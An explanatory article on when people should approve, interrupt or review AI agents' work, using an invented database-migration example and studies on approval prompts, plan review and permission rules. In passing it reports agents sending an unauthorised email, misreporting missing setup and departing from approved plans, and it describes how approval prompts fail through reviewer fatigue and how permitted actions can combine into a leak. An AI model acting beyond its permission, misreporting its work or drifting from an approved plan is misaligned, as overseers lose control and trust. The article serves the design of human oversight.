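# Choosing When to Interrupt an Autonomous AI Workflow

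## What it means to step into an agent's work, and when it can be done

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools, for example to run commands, edit files, look things up or send email. It acts on its own answer, checks what happened and acts again, whereas a chatbot leaves a person to decide what to do with its answer. A run is one execution of a task, from the instruction to the finished result.

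Agents make mistakes, so they need a reviewer who can approve, stop, correct or undo what they do. The reviewer usually can't look at everything. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) starts from the premise that nobody can approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them, and recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. That leaves open where the points should go. The reviewer may check before a mistake is visible, or after it is too late to fix.

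### The loop

A run begins with an instruction. The model drafts a plan and then produces a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that names a tool and what to do with it. The model can't execute anything itself. The software around it, called the harness, reads the call, carries it out and returns the result as more text. The model reads the result and produces the next call, and this repeats until the model reports that the task is done. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that has to add a feature to a large body of code, run the tests and submit the change to the project. The harness puts the steps in order, checks the outputs and deals with failures. A person can step in because the harness sits between the model's choice and its execution, and can hold a call until the person has looked at it.

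*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models the agent as a policy, π(aₜ | hₜ, oₜ, g, c). At step t the agent picks an action aₜ given its internal state hₜ, its latest observation oₜ, the user's goal g and the constraints c. The observation is partial and may be out of date by the time the agent acts on it. The internal state carries over from step to step, so a wrong belief formed early can go unnoticed until a later action depends on it. In a conversation such an error affects only the text, but Chen and colleagues point out that in live software it can delete a file or leak a secret.

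The first sign of trouble can be very small. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) describes a recorded session in which a coding agent tried and failed to read a script at the wrong path, although its own earlier search had found the right one. The agent later reported that a piece of setup was missing, even though it had already inspected source code containing that setup. A supervisor who saw the failed read could have taken over, checked the agent's later claims more closely, or let it continue, but the failed read alone was not enough to decide among these options.

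### A web shop with 40 steps

In an invented example, a web shop has a coding agent move its customer records from an old database to a new one in 40 steps. Steps 1 to 21 read the old database, build the new one, copy the records across and test the copy. Step 22 deletes from the new database every record that the agent classifies as a duplicate. Steps 23 to 33 run more tests and switch the shop over to the new database. Step 34 emails all customers a link for setting a new password. Steps 35 to 38 tidy up, step 39 deletes the old database, and step 40 writes a report.

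Three of the 40 steps delete data or email customers. The email is an irreversible action, meaning one whose effect nobody can undo with acceptable effort or expense. Step 39 is also irreversible, because the shop has kept no other backup. Step 22 is harder to classify, because whether it can be undone changes over time.

Suppose that at step 6 the agent adopts the rule that two records with the same email address belong to the same customer. That is right for most customers, but it is wrong for a married couple who share an email address, and step 22 deletes one of their records. The shop can restore the deleted record from the old database only until step 39.

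### Four times to step in

Before the run, the reviewer can read the plan and limit what the agent may touch. The web shop's plan includes a step like "remove duplicate customers", and the reviewer can prevent the error simply by asking how the agent will recognise a duplicate. But the reviewer has to think of that question before anyone has seen the data go wrong.

The harness can hold a chosen tool call before it runs and show a prompt asking the reviewer to allow or deny it. This is called action-level gating. At step 22, the prompt could show the delete command and the number of records it would remove.

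There are two ways to step into an agent's work during a run. A review point is a planned pause at which the reviewer checks all the work since the last pause. An interrupt is an unplanned stop, triggered by a person or by an automatic monitor that has detected something odd.

After the run, the reviewer inspects the result and corrects it, if necessary by rolling the affected systems back to an earlier state.

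| When | Reviewer time | Delay | Wasted work | Lasting harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run | One careful reading of the plan | The start waits | Almost none | None yet, but errors that arise later get past |
| Before an action | Some at every prompt | The run stands still until someone answers | The steps that led up to a refused action | None from an action the reviewer refuses |
| During the run | High for constant watching, lower for planned pauses | The length of each pause or stop | Whatever the agent built on the mistake | Whatever took effect before the stop |
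| After the run | One review, of a large pile of work | None for the agent, though the result waits | Up to the whole run | Whatever rollback can't restore |

Users first notice how much prompts slow them down. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about the permissions they give agents, and one complained that the tool stops saving time if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". The harm from stepping in too late is easier to overlook until it happens. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, participants fell back on watching the agent and reacting to it. In one task, this failed to stop the agent from sending an unauthorised email, and nearly all of them regretted delegating the task.

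A reviewer who reads the plan can still change everything but knows little about how the run will go. By the end, the reviewer can know much more, but some of the work can no longer be changed. No moment offers both the most information and the most control, so the best time to step in depends on how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it.

### Consent and exception

Aviation faced a version of this choice when autopilots and flight computers took over most of the flying. Researchers there distinguish management by consent, in which the automation does nothing until the pilot agrees, from management by exception, in which it acts unless the pilot objects. An approval prompt is management by consent, while an agent that works as a person watches with a stop button is management by exception.

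Consent and exception differ in practice in what happens when the reviewer doesn't respond. If the web shop's reviewer is at lunch or distracted when the agent reaches step 22, the run waits under consent, but under exception the agent deletes the customers' records. Pilots tend to prefer consent because it keeps them in control, but lean towards exception when time is short, the workload is heavy and the task matters little.

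Management by exception is also harder for the person than it seems. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, reports that as automation took over direct control, pilots made fewer wrong control inputs but more often failed to step in when they should have. Management by consent has a similar problem, because a person can agree to something without understanding it. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly descents in which the automation proposed actions that conflicted with what the pilots or air traffic control wanted, and the pilots often missed the conflict. There is separate evidence on how approval prompts for agents perform.

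Olson describes five roles that the engineer Thomas Sheridan identified for a supervisor: planning, teaching the machine what to do, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the result. Only monitoring and intervening happen while the machine is working. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) builds on Sheridan to argue that with agents, supervision shifts mainly to planning and teaching beforehand and learning afterwards.

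### What developers do

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), one of the few studies of how people supervise agents in ordinary work, found a similar pattern. The researchers interviewed 17 developers who used agents at least weekly in their jobs, for about an hour each, in July and August 2025. They let the participants explain in their own terms what oversight meant to them, and sorted the answers into four forms of work.

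The first is called a priori control, and it consists of the settings and standing instructions that a developer fixes before handing over any task. Developers used it because the agents were unpredictable, and they based the details on failures they had met or could imagine. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Another kept the default settings. Several felt that they had little control whatever they did, and one was using an agent that a different team had set up.

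In co-planning, which also comes before execution, the developer and agent plan a particular task together. Developers turned to this after bad experiences with leaving agents alone. One described an agent that made an important technical decision in one part of a project, lost track of it hours later and decided differently elsewhere, which left a "hodgepodge". Others planned carefully to reduce later review and repair. They drafted plans with the agent, split tasks into pieces they could test separately, and sometimes wrote the crucial code themselves. They found it hard to know how much to spell out, since what is obvious to a programmer may not be obvious to the agent.

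Real-time monitoring, which is probably what most people picture as oversight, was rare. Developers glanced at the logs if they looked at all. They stepped in when they noticed an indirect sign of trouble, such as a run that was taking unusually long or a conversation with too many turns. Stepping in at that point often worked badly. One participant said that the agent didn't get back on track when redirected, so the only remedy was to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start over.

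Participants talked most about post hoc review, which means checking and correcting finished output. Agents left code incomplete or referred to parts of a program that didn't exist, and the developers were accountable for the result. How closely they checked the code depended on what it was for. One read and approved every line of serious production work, while another was content to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. Reviewing code they hadn't written was slow, and after each correction they had to reread everything in case the agent had changed something else.

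So they took shortcuts, such as judging the plan instead of the work, accepting passing tests as proof that the code was right, skimming, and trusting the agent in areas they didn't know. Dhanorkar and colleagues treat these as necessary adaptations, which seems fair given the volume of code. But the shortcuts can all miss a mistaken assumption by the agent. In the web shop, tests built on the agent's own idea of a duplicate would all pass even if that idea was wrong.

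These findings may not apply widely. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The researchers acknowledge that the findings fall neatly into before, during and after execution partly because the interviewers asked about those stages. More important for timing, the participants mostly gave their agents small jobs; one put the typical length at between a few dozen seconds and a minute. The researchers suspect they found so little monitoring because the jobs were so short, and the finding may not hold for a run of several hours.

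The newer study by Salerno and colleagues points that way, though not conclusively. After interviews in summer 2026, they surveyed 115 practitioners; 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary, and 52.3% said they check the result once it has finished. People can interrupt now and then without watching steadily, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. Salerno and colleagues also cover the decision to allow or refuse a single action while the run waits, which has no category of its own among Dhanorkar's four forms.

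### When oversight is meaningful

A person can be present at any of these moments and make no difference. Oversight is meaningful when the reviewer has the information, time, attention and power to change the outcome. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) defines it more narrowly, as monitoring agents in real time and overriding them where necessary, and notes that this is hard when agents work at superhuman speed. That definition would exclude the reviewer who fixed the duplicate rule before the run began, which seems wrong.

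*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a human "in the loop" is no real control if the person gets the wrong evidence or arrives after the change that mattered. Its requirements include an independent basis for judgment, so the agent's own account of what it is doing isn't enough, and a stopping effect, so that a refusal halts the action.

An operator can lack both an understanding of what the automation is doing and a way to override it. Olson recounts the crash of an Airbus A300 at Nagoya in 1994. The copilot had accidentally engaged a mode that directed the autopilot to climb while the crew was trying to land. The pilots were at the controls and fully alert, but they couldn't work out what the automation was doing, and its design at the time didn't let them override it by pushing on the controls. The aircraft stalled and 264 people died.

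The web shop's failures would be more ordinary. If the prompt at step 22 only reads "Remove duplicate records?", the reviewer has no basis for a decision. A prompt that listed some of the matched pairs would show two different first names at the same address. Even that prompt may fail if it follows 21 requests to approve harmless steps and the reviewer has stopped reading. If the reviewer first sees the pairs in the report at step 40, they have all the information and plenty of time to study it, but the old database is already gone.

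## Sorting actions by what a mistake costs and whether it can be undone

The web shop has to find its three risky steps before it can protect them, so placing checks starts with listing everything the agent can do. The harness's list of tools helps, but one tool can allow very different actions. A command line, for example, can print the date or wipe a disk. Logs of earlier runs help more because they show which commands the agent actually runs.

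### Four questions about each action

Sorting starts with whether anyone can undo the action. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts tool calls into five classes, R0 to R4, by the recovery the operator has declared for them, and by default its gate refers anything in R2 to R4 to a person. The software that assigns the class doesn't make backups or carry out the recovery, so whoever deploys the agent has to supply both. Calling an action reversible is therefore a claim about the deployment, and the claim is weak if nobody has tested the backup. For step 22, the backup is the old database.

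An action's reach is separate from its reversibility. An action may affect only the agent's workspace, or it may affect other people and their money. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a post about its coding agent, describes a harm scale from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. The scale combines reach and reversibility, which is fine for grading harm afterwards, but someone deciding where to place checks needs to consider them separately. Switching the shop to its new database affects every customer but may take a minute to reverse, while deleting a programmer's only copy of an afternoon's work affects one person permanently.

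The chance of error is the hardest of the four to quantify. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists conditions that raise it, including freedom to choose the steps, a complex task, and contact with outside systems that may feed the agent hostile text. In the web shop, step 22 is much more likely to go wrong than step 39, because step 22 depends on a rule that the agent made up, while step 39 deletes a single named database.

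Actions also differ in how long their harm takes to become permanent. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) counts a trade as partially reversible if the firm can still cancel it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review it. If the review takes longer, nobody can approve the action in time, and the organisation must either let the system act alone or leave the action to people. Review after the action has a similar limit, since the reviewer has to find and repair the mistake before the harm becomes permanent. The agent runs only 16 steps between steps 22 and 39, which might take it a few minutes.

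| Action in the web shop | Can the shop undo it? | Reach | Chance of error | Time before harm is permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the records | Yes, by deleting the copy | The new database | Low | No limit while the old database exists |
| Delete duplicates (step 22) | Yes, from the old database | Some customers' records | High | Until step 39 |
| Switch to the new database | Yes, by switching back | Every customer | Moderate | Undoing gets harder with each new order |
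| Email all customers (step 34) | No | Every customer | Low | None |
| Delete the old database (step 39) | No | The last copy of the old records | Low | None |

This suggests prompts at steps 34 and 39, and a review of the deleted records some time before step 39. An easier fix is for the shop to keep the old database for another month, which removes step 39 from the run and extends the time for repairing step 22 from minutes to weeks.

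### One command, several classes

A git push sends code from a programmer's machine to a shared repository. A push to the team's private repository is routine, and a later change can correct it, but if the repository is public, strangers may have copied the code before anyone takes it down. Anthropic gives this example to explain why its automatic check on Claude Code's actions looks up the destination of a push. The check also looks at the state of the files before a command that discards unsaved changes, since that command can destroy a day's work unless there are no changes to lose.

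Where an agent writes a file can matter just as much. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system in which agents help scientists run computations. At its middle level of autonomy, agents can edit files in the user's project folders freely but must ask before writing anywhere else in the home directory. A write outside those folders could change the file that sets the agent's own permissions.

Permission changes are hard to place on a scale of reversibility. Changing a permission back takes seconds, but by then the agent may have done things that nobody can reverse. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* puts such actions at the top of its twelve classes and labels them as amplifying risk. Examples are changing the rules that protect a code repository, creating further agents, and giving another agent credentials. Reviewers should rate these actions by the worst outcome they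 make possible.

An action's class depends on the particular call, its target and the state of the system at that moment, so the tool's name is a poor guide to it. Products have still often decided when to ask for approval based on the tool. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) looked at 15 production systems that ask for approval while the agent is running, and found that most asked about each command or call. ChatGPT Actions asked about every call to an outside service, and Claude Code asked about every shell command, although Anthropic has since changed its default.

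*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends blocking some actions outright, allowing low-risk ones automatically and sending the rest to a person. If the classes are too coarse, the system holds up safe actions, but very fine classes make the rules laborious to keep up to date. It is sensible to stop splitting classes when a further split wouldn't change how the system handles an action. Public and private repositories, for example, should be separate classes because one needs a prompt and the other doesn't.

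### What a prompt is worth

After sorting the actions, the reviewer still has to decide which ones warrant a prompt, and can do so by comparing expected losses, meaning the average loss per action over many similar actions. The values below are illustrative except d, which comes from an Anthropic test that showed paid testers a dangerous command.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| q | Chance that the action is wrong | 0.01 (illustrative) |
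| H | Harm if a wrong action stands | $10,000 (illustrative) |
| L | Cost if someone catches it later and undoes it | $20 (illustrative) |
| c | Cost of one prompt, including the delay | $1 (illustrative) |
| d | Catch rate at the prompt | 0.136 (measured) |
| v | Cost of later review, per action | $0.20 (illustrative) |
| r | Chance that later review catches the error in time | 0.9 (illustrative) |

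With no check at all, the expected cost is qH, or $100. With a prompt, the shop pays c every time, and a wrong action still gets through with probability 1 − d:

Gating = c + q(1 − d)H = $1 + 0.01 × 0.864 × $10,000 = $87.40

Subtracting this from qH shows that a prompt is better than no prompt when qdH exceeds c. Here qdH is $13.60, which is more than c, so the prompt is worth its cost.

Later review costs v every time. If the action was wrong, the reviewer catches it in time with probability r and the shop pays only L. Otherwise it pays H:

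Later review = v + q[rL + (1 − r)H] = $0.20 + 0.01 × ($18 + $1,000) = $10.38

Later review costs less than an eighth as much as the prompt, even though the prompt comes before any harm. This result doesn't depend much on r = 0.9, which may be too high, since the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed often skimmed finished work. With the other values unchanged, later review stays ahead until r falls to about 0.13, roughly the catch rate of the prompt. To match later review at r = 0.9, reviewers at the prompt would have to catch about 91% of wrong actions.

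If nobody can undo the action, then L = H and the result flips:

Later review = $0.20 + 0.01 × $10,000 = $100.20

Gating still costs $87.40, so it is the cheaper option. The increase from $10.38 to $100.20 shows why *Builder, Defender, Breaker* calls reversibility the most important criterion for how far to automate an action.

The same thing happens when a repair was possible but the review comes too late. If the web shop's reviewer first looks at the deleted records at step 40, r is zero, and later review again costs $100.20, no matter how cheap the repair would have been at step 38.

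Gating is still the better option for irreversible actions, but a prompt with this catch rate leaves $86.40 of the original $100 in expected harm. For an action as dangerous as step 39, the shop would do better to make the action reversible, take it away from the agent, or help reviewers catch more mistakes.

Using both a prompt and a later review on the reversible action costs about $10.00 if the two catch errors independently, compared with $10.38 for later review alone. That 38-cent saving is probably an overestimate, because a mistake that looks right at the prompt may well look right later too.

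The comparison ignores the harm of refusing a correct action, and it treats H as one number when the same mistake may do very different amounts of harm. It also uses averages. A large company can absorb a 1% chance of losing $10,000 many times over, but a small shop shouldn't treat a 1% chance of bankruptcy as a modest yearly expense. This is one reason *Can You Undo It?* keeps limits on severity and authority alongside its reversibility classes.

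### Needless prompts weaken the ones that matter

Reviewers can become less attentive as prompts accumulate, so d may fall rather than stay constant, as assumed so far. In Anthropic's test, testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. For the irreversible action above, that drop cuts the value of a prompt (qdH) from $17 to $5.

It also changes which actions are worth a prompt. With q = 0.01 and c = $1, gating beats no check when H is above $588 at a catch rate of 17%, but H must be above $2,000 at a catch rate of 5%. Suppose a run contains 50 actions that would each do $1,000 of harm if wrong. Each seems to merit a prompt when considered alone, because the prompt would save $1.70 and cost $1. But if the shop gates all 50, the reviewer is tired by the end, and the last prompts save only about 50 cents each, less than they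 cost.

The test for a new prompt should therefore include the harm it does to the others:

Gate if qdH > c + (the drop in d that this prompt causes) × (the sum of qH over the important prompts still to come)

Suppose the catch rate falls evenly from 17% to 5% over 50 prompts, or by 0.24 percentage points per prompt. If five irreversible actions are still to come, each with a qH of $100, one more prompt now adds 0.0024 × $500 = $1.20 of expected harm from those actions. That brings the prompt's total cost to $2.20, so the $1,000 action that seemed worth a prompt no longer is.

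Nobody has measured the decline precisely enough to use these cent figures as a budget, but its direction is clear enough to act on. An administrator who adds a prompt "just in case" may make the run less safe, and the damage will appear at some other prompt, where it is hard to trace back to the added one.

### What current guidance asks for

Human oversight is the last of ten principles in the Singapore Consensus's companion report on managing agents. The principle matches human decisions to risk, reversibility and sensitivity. It allows four forms of oversight, which are approval before an action, monitoring during the run, reviewing actions in batches, and oversight with help from AI. It also lets developers relax approval requirements once an agent has proved reliable.

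Other guidance agrees on the main idea. IMDA names four triggers for human approval: high stakes, irreversibility, unusual behaviour, and limits that users set themselves, such as a maximum purchase price. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other cybersecurity agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, tells organisations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. It also says that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when an action needs approval. This is sound advice because the web shop's agent, which has mistaken what it is deleting for duplicates, would also rate the deletion as harmless.

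The guidance is too vague to apply easily. The six agencies forbid "high impact" actions without human approval but don't define the term. Their examples are system resets, deletion of critical records and network egress (data leaving the organisation's network). Read literally, network egress could cover every web search an agent makes. The Singapore Consensus doesn't explain how to weigh its three factors against each other, and its advice to organisations that deploy agents replaces sensitivity with complexity. IMDA gives examples instead of thresholds. Some of this vagueness is unavoidable, because a sum that is trivial for a bank could ruin a web shop.

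A bigger problem is that the factors can conflict. IMDA counts sending communications as irreversible, so its second trigger would require a prompt for every message, including a note telling a colleague that a test has finished. If a mistake in that note would do $5 of harm, the prompt would save less than a cent. The expected-cost comparison can roughly settle such cases. IMDA and the Singapore Consensus both warn about tired reviewers, but neither suggests how many prompts are too many.

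IMDA's most detailed example is Dayos, a company that uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests. Dayos scored every type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act once the user confirms, with a biweekly audit of a sample |
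| 30% | Changes to account lists, failed connections between systems | Diagnose and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Security changes, permission changes, releases to live systems | Nothing |

Keeping the agent away from top-tier actions makes sense, given how little a prompt achieves there. The bottom tier is less convincing, because Dayos treats its actions as fully reversible when some can do lasting damage that a later audit can't correct. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, the company can change the password again but can't take back what the impostor has read. Asking the user to confirm doesn't help, since the user is the impostor. It is also unclear why an access request belongs in the bottom tier and a permission change in the top one, since granting access usually means changing a permission. Dayos's three questions cover severity and reversibility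 but not how long it takes for harm to become permanent, which determines whether a periodic audit can catch an error in time.

Oversight in practice doesn't closely match the guidance either. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's figures for customers who connect to its models through their own software. Some form of human oversight covers 87% of tool calls on simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Complex tasks aren't always more harmful, but they give the agent more chances to go wrong.

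The Singapore Consensus also doesn't provide enough support for relaxing approvals for a reliable agent. Reliability lowers q but doesn't change H. If q fell from 1% to 0.1%, a prompt on the irreversible action above would still save $1.36 and cost $1. To be 95% confident that q is below 0.1%, someone has to see about 3,000 similar actions in a row without a mistake. Someone also has to check those actions properly, and a log of approvals doesn't show that anyone did. If reviewers block 13.6% of wrong actions, the log of refusals contains only about one mistake in seven.

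## Reviewing the plan and setting rules before the run starts

Prompts during a run catch few wrong actions, so it helps to settle as much as possible beforehand. The reviewer can approve or edit the agent's plan, answer its questions, and set standing rules. A standing rule makes the harness allow a kind of action, block it, or ask about it each time. The harness enforces these rules, but plans and answers are only text that the model reads and may not follow.

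### Editing the plan

Several coding agents offer plan review as a separate mode. In xAI's *Plan Mode*, the agent reads the code and drafts a plan, but edits nothing until the user approves it. xAI recommends the mode for unclear requirements and large refactors, and advises users to skip it for renames and obvious bug fixes. Claude Code also has a plan mode, which users can turn on with a keyboard shortcut.

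*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a research prototype from Microsoft that browses the web and runs code. The prototype first asks a question if the task seems unclear, then shows its plan as a list of steps in ordinary language. The user can rewrite steps or request a new plan, and nothing runs until the user accepts. Ordinary language is easier for users to read than a program, but less precise. For example, a step like "remove duplicate customers" doesn't define a duplicate.

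Changing a plan is easy before the run starts because no work depends on it yet. In the web shop, correcting the duplicate rule before the run takes one sentence, but correcting it after step 22 also means finding the deleted records, restoring them and repeating the tests.

People edit plans when given the chance. In a study of 12 people, Mozannar and colleagues found that participants often changed the plan, usually to add personal preferences. Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024) built Cocoa, a document editor in which scientists and an agent share a plan for searching and reading research papers. In a lab study, 16 researchers edited 28 of the 86 steps they completed. They found Cocoa easier to steer than a chat window using the same model, but no more useful. Some of their best changes came after the first results, when they could act on preferences they hadn't known about when the run started.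 One participant saw the papers that a search step had found, reran the step for preferred journals and conferences, and then revised the rest of the plan.

There is little evidence on how much plan review improves the outcome. Mozannar and colleagues tested an agent on 162 questions from GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants. The agent answered 30.3% correctly alone and 51.9% with help from a second model, which played the user and had a human-written solution plan. But the simulated user also helped when the agent got stuck and supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, so the better plan may account for only a small part of the gain.

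### Why users reject 39% of plans and 3% of prompts

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of permission prompts, according to figures Anthropic published in August 2026. Anthropic takes this to mean that users scrutinise plans more. That is plausible, since users see a plan while they are still thinking about the task, whereas dozens of permission prompts arrive partway through it.

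But the rejection rate also depends on how often the agent is wrong. Let q again be the chance of an error and d the catch rate, and let f be the chance that a reviewer rejects something acceptable:

Rejection rate = qd + (1 − q)f

A reviewer who catches 90% of errors and never rejects anything acceptable would reject 39% of plans if 43% were wrong, and 3% of commands if 3.3% were wrong. Reviewers could therefore be equally careful with plans and commands and still reject them at these different rates.

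Plans are probably wrong more often than the actions in prompts, most of which are routine commands. The agent drafts plans from a short instruction, and users who follow advice like xAI's request them mainly when the task is unclear. Users may also reject a plan they mostly like to get one step changed, which wastes little effort because no work is under way. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the rejected plans were faulty or what users did next.

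Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands planted among their prompts, which is separate evidence of inattention to prompts. The closest equivalent for plans isn't encouraging either. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked with an agent on six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency and setting an alarm. Three of the six plans had flaws. About half the participants could edit the plans, and the rest could not. The researchers asked everyone whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome.

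Among those who couldn't edit, between 79% and 97% trusted the flawed plans, depending on the task and the group. Some of that trust was reasonable, since one flawed plan still led to the right result 78% of the time without human help. Trust in the currency plan was more clearly misplaced. At least 80% of these participants trusted it, even though it combined two transactions into one step and the agent always missed one of them.

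Editing helped with the currency plan, but only 10% to 13% of runs then succeeded. Across all six tasks, editing slightly lowered plan quality because people made good plans worse. In the alarm task, the success rate fell from 95% to 75% when participants could edit the plan but not the actions that followed.

The agent in this study ran on GPT-3.5, which is now very old, and participants had to learn a strict format for plans. Both probably made editing look worse than it would today. The misplaced trust may well persist, since a stronger model can write a more convincing plan even when the plan is wrong.

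### Answering questions early

When the agent asks a good question, the reviewer doesn't have to find the gaps in the plan alone. The web shop's agent could ask whether two customers can share an email address, which anyone who knows the shop can answer in seconds. Several participants in Mozannar's study wanted more questions when a task was vague, and two preferred to get them all at once.

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how quickly an answer loses its value. They removed a piece of information from each of 84 tasks and supplied it at a fixed point between 10% and 90% of the way through the run. Some agents had the information from the start, and others never got it. The experiment covered four models and more than 6,000 runs.

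The researchers reason that a late answer can't help with work that already rests on a wrong guess:

Value of an answer at step t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

C(t) is the share of steps so far that depend on the missing information. If the agent has the wrong goal, nearly every step depends on the goal, so C is high almost immediately. If it lacks a data source, only the steps that use that data are affected.

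This formula counts steps but doesn't measure harm. In the web shop, perhaps three of the first 39 steps depend on the duplicate rule, so C is about 0.08. An answer after step 39 would then keep up to 92% of its value under the formula, even though the shop has just deleted the records it needs for the repair.

The table gives the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds, for two kinds of missing information and two sets of tasks.

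| What was missing | Tasks | Answer at 10% | At 50% | At 90% | Never | Known from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | Short tool-use tasks | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| The goal | Coding | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.83 |
| A data source | Short tool-use tasks | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| A data source | Coding | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.83 |

On the tool-use tasks, an answer about the goal helped almost as much 10% of the way through as at the start. An answer given at 30% had lost most of its value, and the success rate was 0.50. These tasks took only 6 to 20 steps, so 10% means the first or second step.

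Gulati and colleagues say in their summary that any answer after the halfway point is worse than none, but in their own coding results even answers given 90% of the way through a run beat no answer. They also say that information about a data source keeps its value until about halfway, but on the tool-use tasks the evidence for this is a difference between 0.36 and 0.33. Each row covers only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, and in both coding rows the agents did better with an answer at 10% than with full instructions from the start, which must be noise. There is still a good case for settling the goal first, because agents waste work before a late answer even when the answer helps. On a third set of tasks, which simulated office work, about 22% of the steps before an answer at 90% would have been unnecessary with full instructions.

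Agents can't be relied on to ask in time. In 300 further sessions on the office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52% of sessions, and its first question came on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of sessions, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models may do better, but it is safer to have the agent list its open questions before its first tool call.

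### An approved plan doesn't bind the agent

Once the run starts, the model chooses each action from everything it has read so far, and the plan is a shrinking part of that text. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, call the plan "only advisory". They analysed 21,120 runs in which an agent fixed bugs in real software, with four models and eight variations on the instructions. The standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a test, patch the code, and validate the patch. They score how well a run follows the plan by combining three fractions:

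Compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

Coverage is the share of planned phases that the agent carries out, and order is the share that it carries out in the right sequence. Fidelity falls when the agent adds phases of its own. An agent that finds the code, patches it and then stops scores 2/4 on both coverage and order and 1 on fidelity, so its compliance is 0.63.

Three of the four models tended to skip reproducing the bug. When the researchers moved that phase after the patch in the plan, the fourth model still reproduced the bug first. Repeating the plan every five steps improved the success rate of all four models, which fits the idea that a plan loses influence as the run gets longer.

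Departing from the plan isn't always a mistake. GPT-5 mini mostly skipped phases on easy bugs, where it didn't need them. Liu and colleagues also found that an incomplete plan was worse than no plan, so a reviewer should be careful about deleting steps that look redundant. Their plans were general workflows, though, and agents may be more or less likely to follow a specific plan that a user has approved.

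Some systems ask for approval again when the plan changes. Mozannar and colleagues built this into Magentic-UI, where the lead agent regularly checks whether the plan still works and returns to the user if it doesn't. This only covers changes the agent recognises. In the web shop, the agent's bad rule at step 6 wouldn't trigger a new approval, because the agent is still removing duplicate customers, as the reviewer agreed. The reviewer would have a better chance of catching the rule if the plan had to state how the agent will make such decisions. The plan could also schedule review points during the run.

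### Rules that the harness enforces

Standing rules still apply when the plan changes, because the harness checks each tool call against them. According to Anthropic, a rule in Claude Code that denies an action applies in every mode, including the one that skips permission prompts. The web shop's reviewer could set rules that let the agent read the old database but never delete it, and that require approval before it deletes anything from the new one.

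Users can easily write rules that allow too much. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to allow shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python. The second kind of rule is hardly narrower, since a Python program can also delete files. Claude Code's automatic check now ignores such broad rules while it is running.

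Narrow rules have a different weakness, which the title of *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes. If one rule lets an agent read customer records and another lets it send email, the agent can leak the records without breaking either rule.

### When people write their own rules

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared standing rules with two other ways of deciding what an agent may do. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, all supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of email, a trip to the airport and evening tasks. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for what the user had requested. The other seven were overreach, or actions beyond the request, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages and posting publicly that the user was travelling.

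One group approved or denied every action. In a second group, a model let eight actions through and referred ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

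| | Approval of every action | Model review | Own standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

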